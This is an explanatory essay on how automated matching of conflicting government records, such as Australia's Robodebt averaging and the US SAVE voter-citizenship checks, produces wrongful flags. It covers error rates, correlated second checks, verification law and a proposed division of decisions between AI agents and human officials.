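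The tax office had each person's annual income, and the welfare agency had the income that people on benefits reported every fortnight. Robodebt divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in each fortnight. Suppose a man earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost his job and claimed benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. His annual income of A$26,000 would average A$1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit fell by 50 cents for every dollar earned, he would appear to owe A$500 for each of the 13 fortnights on benefits, or A$6,500, even though he owed nothing.

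The agency asked people to disprove such debts, sometimes with payslips several years old, and used the average if they could not. In 2019 the government conceded in court that averaging alone could not establish a debt. The judge who approved a settlement in 2021 said the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. A royal commission in 2023 called the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

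Both records could be correct, since they covered different periods. An annual income figure might justify asking someone about that year, but it can't show what they earned in a particular fortnight.

### Citizenship checks on American voters

The United States has a similar problem with SAVE (Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements), a Department of Homeland Security (DHS) system built to check the immigration status of people applying for benefits. In 2025, DHS connected it to Social Security records and let states upload their whole voter rolls, according to NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026).

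The Department of Justice's *Application to Stay the Order of the United States District Court* (2026) and the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's ruling in *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (2026) describe how a check works:

1. The state uploads each voter's name, date of birth and full or partial Social Security number.
2. SAVE searches the Social Security file. If that file lists the voter as a living citizen, the check ends.
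3. If it doesn't, and DHS has an immigration number for the voter, SAVE searches 16 more federal systems. Without such a number, the automated search stops and the state gets a request for more information.
4. If those systems don't confirm citizenship either, an analyst reviews the case.
5. If the answer is still anything other than "citizen", the state must ask the voter for proof.

The second step can go wrong because immigrants who become citizens don't have to tell the Social Security Administration until they need a new card or claim a benefit. The file may therefore list them as foreigners for years. The Administration warns that its citizenship data, though accurate for its own programmes, may be out of date for other uses.

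The American Immigration Council's *Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements (SAVE)* (2026) explains that SAVE searches other databases and inherits their errors. The Institute for Responsive Government's *An Updated Federal System to Verify Voter Citizenship* (2025) reports that DHS's immigration agency called SAVE "a single, reliable source" when it announced the new version. That description could mislead an AI agent.

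### How often the flags were wrong

According to the government's figures, SAVE had checked more than 65 million voters in 26 states by September 2026 and flagged 28,635 of them, or about 44 in every 100,000, as potential noncitizens.

A December 2026 evaluation of four jurisdictions by the Bipartisan Policy Center, a think tank, found that 22% of the people SAVE flagged as possible noncitizens were citizens, according to News From The States' *After DHS flagged possible noncitizen voters* (2026). If that share held nationally, SAVE would have wrongly flagged about 6,300 citizens, or roughly one in every 10,000 voters it checked. More than a fifth of the names on a list can therefore be wrong even when very few of the voters checked are wrongly flagged.

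Nissenbaum (2026), in *Disputed federal tool used to check voter citizenship is unreliable, but valuable*, describes the same result as SAVE misidentifying "at least one in five American voters". Taken literally, this would mean at least 13 million of the 65 million voters checked. The sentence leaves out the group from which the fraction was calculated, and an agent that copied it would spread the mistake.

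DHS reported to Congress that its manual checks were 98% accurate in 2025, down from 99% the year before, and lowered its target from 99% to 97%, according to The Washington Times (2026). The 98% and the 22% could both be correct, because they have different denominators. Suppose analysts review 1,000 people, correctly identify all 71 noncitizens and wrongly flag 20 of the 929 citizens. They are right in 98% of cases, but 20 of their 91 flags, or 22%, are wrong.

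Reports differ on how many flagged voters in Travis County, Texas, had already proved their citizenship. The Fulcrum mentions 11, the District Court cites an investigation that put the share at 25% of the county's matches, and The Washington Times reports 65 of 97, or 67%. The reports may reflect different stages of the checking, but they don't explain the gap. All three figures leave out citizens whose proof was not yet on file, so none gives the full error rate.

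Elsewhere in Texas, reporters found errors affecting at least 87 voters in 29 counties. In Duval County, all three flagged voters were citizens, according to The Texas Tribune. These cases show that errors happen, but not how often, because the reporters were looking for them.

The definition of "voter" also caused trouble. DHS announced that it had found about 2,500 noncitizen voters in Georgia. Groves (2026) reports in *Most ‘noncitizen voters’ DHS found in Georgia were never voters at all* that most of them had applied to register but were still "pending" and had never been on the rolls.

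### The government's reply

The Department of Justice argues that SAVE "does not disqualify any voter" because it only shows states whether the federal government can confirm someone's citizenship, and the states decide how to act. The department also says that SAVE never definitively identifies anyone as a noncitizen. That is hard to reconcile with the court's account, in which one possible response is "Lawful Permanent Resident", a status that citizens do not have.

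The more serious problem is how counties act on a SAVE response. Texas told them to treat SAVE results as weak matches that needed investigation, unlike a confirmed death record, which leads to removal without notice, according to The Texas Tribune (2025). This was a sensible precaution, but the state also told counties to demand proof from flagged voters and remove those who didn't respond. A voter whose status wasn't confirmed in one database could then lose their registration because the letter went to an old address.

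Nel, one of the affected voters, told NPR's *Trump's SAVE tool is looking for noncitizen voters* (2025) about voting for almost ten years before getting such a notice. Nel's registration was still cancelled when Nel gave evidence in the court case. Three other naturalised citizens gave similar evidence, and the government did not dispute it.

SAVE's defenders have a reasonable case for using it as a first step. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that Jane Nelson, the Texas secretary of state, raised errors with DHS but still called SAVE "a critically important data set" and urged counties to use every available source. The Bipartisan Policy Center similarly concluded that SAVE performs poorly when used alone to determine citizenship but is useful as an initial screen.

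The threshold formula supports that distinction. If 78% of flags are right, cancelling every flagged registration makes sense only if a wrongful cancellation is less than about 3.5 times as bad as leaving a noncitizen registered. The same 78% accuracy easily justifies looking for further evidence.

The District Court blocked the new version of SAVE in June 2026, mainly on privacy grounds. In September the Supreme Court allowed it to operate again while the case continues, over a dissent that stressed the risk to recently naturalised citizens. A wrong record could also cause someone to lose their home under a proposal the US housing department made in February 2026. The department would check the citizenship or immigration status of everyone who receives or applies for help under certain programmes, according to EPIC (2026), a privacy group that is also suing over SAVE.

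### The strike on a school in Minab

Modern AI may have contributed to a much deadlier case, a strike on a school in Minab that killed about 120 children during the US-Israeli war on Iran in 2026. Maven, an AI targeting system from Palantir, had helped the US military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, from November 2026, describes press reports in which US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI.

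Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November, so the cause is still unsettled.

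The suggested causes call for different remedies. If the intelligence was outdated, somebody needed to confirm shortly before the strike what the building was being used for, as with any record that may be out of date. If people ignored warnings, a newer record would not have helped unless a warning could also stop the strike. In either case, all the checking had to happen before the strike, because a strike cannot be reversed, whereas a person who loses a benefit can appeal and get the money back.

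### When a second lookup counts

A second check can turn a weak flag into strong evidence, but only if it doesn't repeat the first check's mistakes. In the example with one million people, suppose the office runs a second check with the same accuracy on everyone it flagged. If the errors are independent, 490 ineligible people and 25 eligible ones remain, so about 95.1% of those flagged twice are ineligible. That is just below the 95.2% threshold that applies if treating an eligible person as ineligible is 20 times as bad as the reverse.

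Now suppose the second database inherited some of the first one's errors, because it copied entries or drew on the same original.

| Share of wrong flags that the second database inherits | Eligible people flagged twice | Chance that someone flagged twice is ineligible |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 95% |
| 1% | 75 | 87% |
| 10% | 522 | 48% |
| 50% | 2,511 | 16% |
| All | 4,998 | 9% |

If the second database inherits even one wrong flag in a hundred, the office can no longer come close to the threshold. If it inherits all of them, the second lookup adds no information, and an agent that reports "two databases agree" would make a 9% chance look like near certainty.

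Texas tried both kinds of second check. It planned to run the 97 flagged names from Travis County through SAVE again to look for updates, The Texas Tribune reports. This could find a Social Security entry that had changed since the first search, but not a naturalisation that nobody had reported. The state also began comparing its list of 2,724 flagged voters with citizenship documents people had shown to the Department of Public Safety, which issues driving licences, according to Votebeat (2026). Those documents were separate evidence, but the state checked them only after it had sent the list to the counties.

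An agent can test a second source by asking whether the error it suspects would appear there too. For a citizen whose naturalisation never reached Social Security, the answers would be:

| Second source | Would it repeat the error? |
|---|---|
| The same SAVE search a week later | Yes, unless someone has updated the Social Security file |
| A state database that imports its citizenship codes from Social Security | Yes |
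| DHS's own naturalisation records | Usually not, if the search uses the right immigration number |
| Documents shown to the licensing office | Not if the person showed proof of citizenship there |
| The person's naturalisation certificate | No |

By this test, the 16 extra systems that SAVE searches can provide independent evidence, because DHS handles naturalisations itself. But SAVE searches them only if it has an immigration number.

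Separate databases can also lack the same fact. DHS told Congress that its most common errors concern people born abroad as citizens who never obtained an official record of their citizenship, and children who became citizens through a parent without updating their files. An agent could search every federal system for such a person and find no sign of citizenship. Each additional failed search would add little evidence that the person is not a citizen, because none of the databases would be expected to have a record.

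A third possibility is that the two entries belong to different people. OPB's *Experts raise alarms over Census Bureau report Trump is touting* (2026) reports a warning from Amy O'Hara, who used to run the Census Bureau's centre for research on administrative records, that mismatched voter and citizenship files can inflate counts of noncitizen voters. If both lookups use the same mistyped Social Security number, the results may agree and still describe the wrong person. An agent should therefore confirm the match with a detail it did not use in the search.

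### Verification and notice in law

American law has required a second look at some computer matches since 1988. Under the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act, an agency may not cut or refuse a federal benefit because of a match until it has done three things:

1. It has independently verified the information. For income, this includes the amount, whether the person actually had access to it, and the period in which they had it.
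2. It has sent the person a notice that states the findings and explains how to contest them.
3. It has waited for the person to respond, normally for 30 days if the programme has no period of its own.

An agency that averaged annual income, as Robodebt did, would fail the first step because it would not know when the person had earned the money. However, an agency's internal data board can waive verification for certain reliable benefit data, and an agency can act sooner if public health or safety is at risk.

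The Act defines matching programmes mainly in terms of federal benefits and federal staff records, so it may not protect a voter. The League of Women Voters (2026) argued that the SAVE overhaul violated the Act's requirements, and DHS (2026) replied that the claims had no merit. The court decided the case on other grounds and did not resolve this question. A separate federal law bans states from systematically removing voters from the rolls within 90 days of a federal election, although the Trump administration disputes that the ban covers noncitizens.

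A duty of accuracy applies more widely. The US Privacy Act requires federal agencies to keep records accurate, relevant, timely and complete enough to be fair to the person. The District Court thought it "evident" that SAVE had violated this duty, but did not base its decision on the violation. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to take every reasonable step to correct inaccurate personal data. People who dispute an entry can also demand that the organisation restrict use of the entry while checking it.

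The GDPR also limits decisions made solely by automated means that have legal or similarly significant effects. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score is itself an automated decision, rather than preparation for someone else's, if a lender draws strongly on it. If the office receiving an agency's flags nearly always follows them, the agency could therefore not rely in Europe on the argument that its system only produces flags.

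Rules written for AI add further duties. In April 2025 the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which requires federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI systems, assess their impact, monitor them, train the staff who use them, and provide human oversight and a way to appeal. A system is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The EU's AI Act classes systems that judge eligibility for essential public benefits as high-risk and sets duties on data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.

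These AI rules wouldn't have covered much of the harm described above. The White House memorandum doesn't bind state election offices or cover national security systems, so it doesn't apply to the Texas counties or to military targeting. A fixed formula such as income averaging would probably not count as AI. An office that wants to protect people from bad matches should apply the same safeguards to every match, whatever kind of program produced it.

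### What an agent may settle alone

Under the untested proposal below, an agent can finish work that helps the person or changes nothing, but an official makes any decision that would harm the person.

| Situation | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| The difference doesn't affect the outcome, such as a misspelt street name | Settles it and records the change |
| Independent evidence clears the person | Closes the case in the person's favour and reports the error to the database responsible |
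| A law names the record that counts, the entry is current and the person qualifies | Grants the request, up to a value set by the office |
| The outcome would refuse, reduce, cancel or recover something | Refers it |
| The two records may belong to different people | Refers it, without merging the records |
| A place may be in danger | Issues a warning under rules agreed in advance, then refers it |
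| The action could injure someone or can't be undone | Refers it and takes no action until a person with authority has checked the evidence |

Passing a flag to another office also counts as a harmful action. By March 2026, DHS had referred more than 20,000 names to its investigators, and a citizen on that list could be questioned about a crime because of an outdated file.

Before it refers a case, the agent should do the work that might make referral unnecessary:

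1. Confirm that the records describe the same person and the same fact.
2. Compare their dates and definitions, and check that each entry was valid at the time in question.
3. Search for evidence with a separate origin, starting with documents the government already holds.
4. If the conflict remains, leave the person's current payment or registration in place.
5. Send the official the evidence on both sides and a draft letter to the person.

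The official then needs to see what the agent found and what it failed to find. For an invented voter, the file could contain these entries:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Proposed action | Ask for proof of citizenship; no cancellation |
| Record against her | Social Security file: foreign resident with permission to work, last updated in 2014 |
| Record in her favour | Voter registration form, signed in 2020, declaring that she is a citizen |
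| Basis for the match | Name, date of birth, full Social Security number |
| Other evidence sought | No citizenship documents at the licensing office; DHS naturalisation records not searched for lack of an immigration number |
| What is unknown | Whether she became a citizen between 2014 and 2020 |
| Who decides | A named county official |
| How she can respond | Which documents count, where to send them, by when, and whom to call |

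The dates make it obvious that the two records could both be correct, which a file containing only "potential noncitizen" would hide. They also allow a clearer letter:

> A federal record last updated in 2014 lists you as a foreign resident. You may have become a citizen since then. Please send us a copy of your naturalisation certificate or US passport by 30 April, or call us if you have neither. You remain registered to vote while we check.

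If she doesn't reply, the official doesn't know why. She may have moved, been ill or mistaken the letter for a fraud. The Washington Times (2026) reported evidence in the SAVE case that some valid voters lost their registrations after not answering such queries. The agent should therefore record silence as missing information, try another address or a phone number, and leave any cancellation to the official.

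The office should also send the correction to the database that caused the problem, or the person may have to prove her citizenship again at the next check. People can ask DHS to correct a SAVE record by visiting a local office, phoning or filing a formal request, but the American Immigration Council (2025) doubts that these routes give people enough help when an office wrongly denies them benefits. An agent that already has the evidence can prepare the request. It should also list any offices that received the wrong entry, because an error can remain in other databases after someone has corrected the original, according to Protect Democracy's *DOGE and state voter rolls*.

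### Whether human review is real

A person can approve a list of names mechanically. Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and argued in 2022 that people generally can't do what those policies expect of them. Worse, having a reviewer can make a faulty system seem safe and let its developers shift blame to the reviewer.

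The time available for review matters a great deal. Striking 1,000 targets in 24 hours means an average of one every 86 seconds. Many people may have worked in parallel or prepared targets in advance, so the figure doesn't show how long anyone spent on the school in Minab. But an office can calculate how much time its own reviews need. One official who spends half an hour on each of the 5,493 flagged people in the invented example would need about 2,750 hours, or well over a year. If the office gives that official a month, it has in effect decided that most people will get no real review.

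Agencies may also skip a step in the official procedure. GAO's *Immigration Status Verification for Benefits*, an audit by the US Congress's watchdog, tracked how often agencies using SAVE did not start additional verification when the system prompted them to.

These are good reasons to doubt a rule that says only "a human must approve". They are weaker reasons to let the agent decide, since it would still rely on the same records and nobody would be checking. An office can also measure whether its reviewers notice errors:

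- It can mix in cases whose correct outcome it already knows. If officials approve cancellation for 10 of 50 known citizens, the review misses at least a fifth of such errors.
- Reviewers can record their own judgement before they see the agent's recommendation.
- The office can compare how often officials overturn flags with how often later evidence proves the flags wrong. If 22% of flags are wrong and officials overturn 1%, the review isn't working.

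An office that fails these tests should narrow the list until officials have time to examine each case, or stop taking adverse action based on the match. The easiest way to start is to remove people whom independent evidence has already cleared, and an agent can do much of that work.

### When waiting does harm

Careful review takes time, and the person may suffer while waiting. A family waiting for a housing decision needs somewhere to sleep in the meantime, and a voter who proves her citizenship the day after an election has missed her chance to vote in it. Delay also costs the public money if payments continue to people who don't qualify.

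When records conflict, an office that is already paying someone a benefit can usually keep paying it until an official decides. Keeping things as they are would leave new applicants without help, so the office can make them a provisional payment, set a deadline for the decision and put urgent cases first. An agent can help by finding the missing document in a day instead of a month.

Suppose the woman with two birth years on file qualifies for her pension now if the earlier year is right, or a year from now if the later one is. If the law allows it, the office could start paying her now and check her birth certificate afterwards. It would then pay her at most a year too early, while refusing her could leave her without income for that year.

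A provisional payment also carries a risk, because the office may later ask for the money back. For someone who has already spent it on rent, an unexpected debt can be as harmful as a refusal. Before she accepts, the office should tell her how much she might have to repay and over what period. It should also have a rule for waiving repayment when she gave correct information and the mistake was in the office's records.
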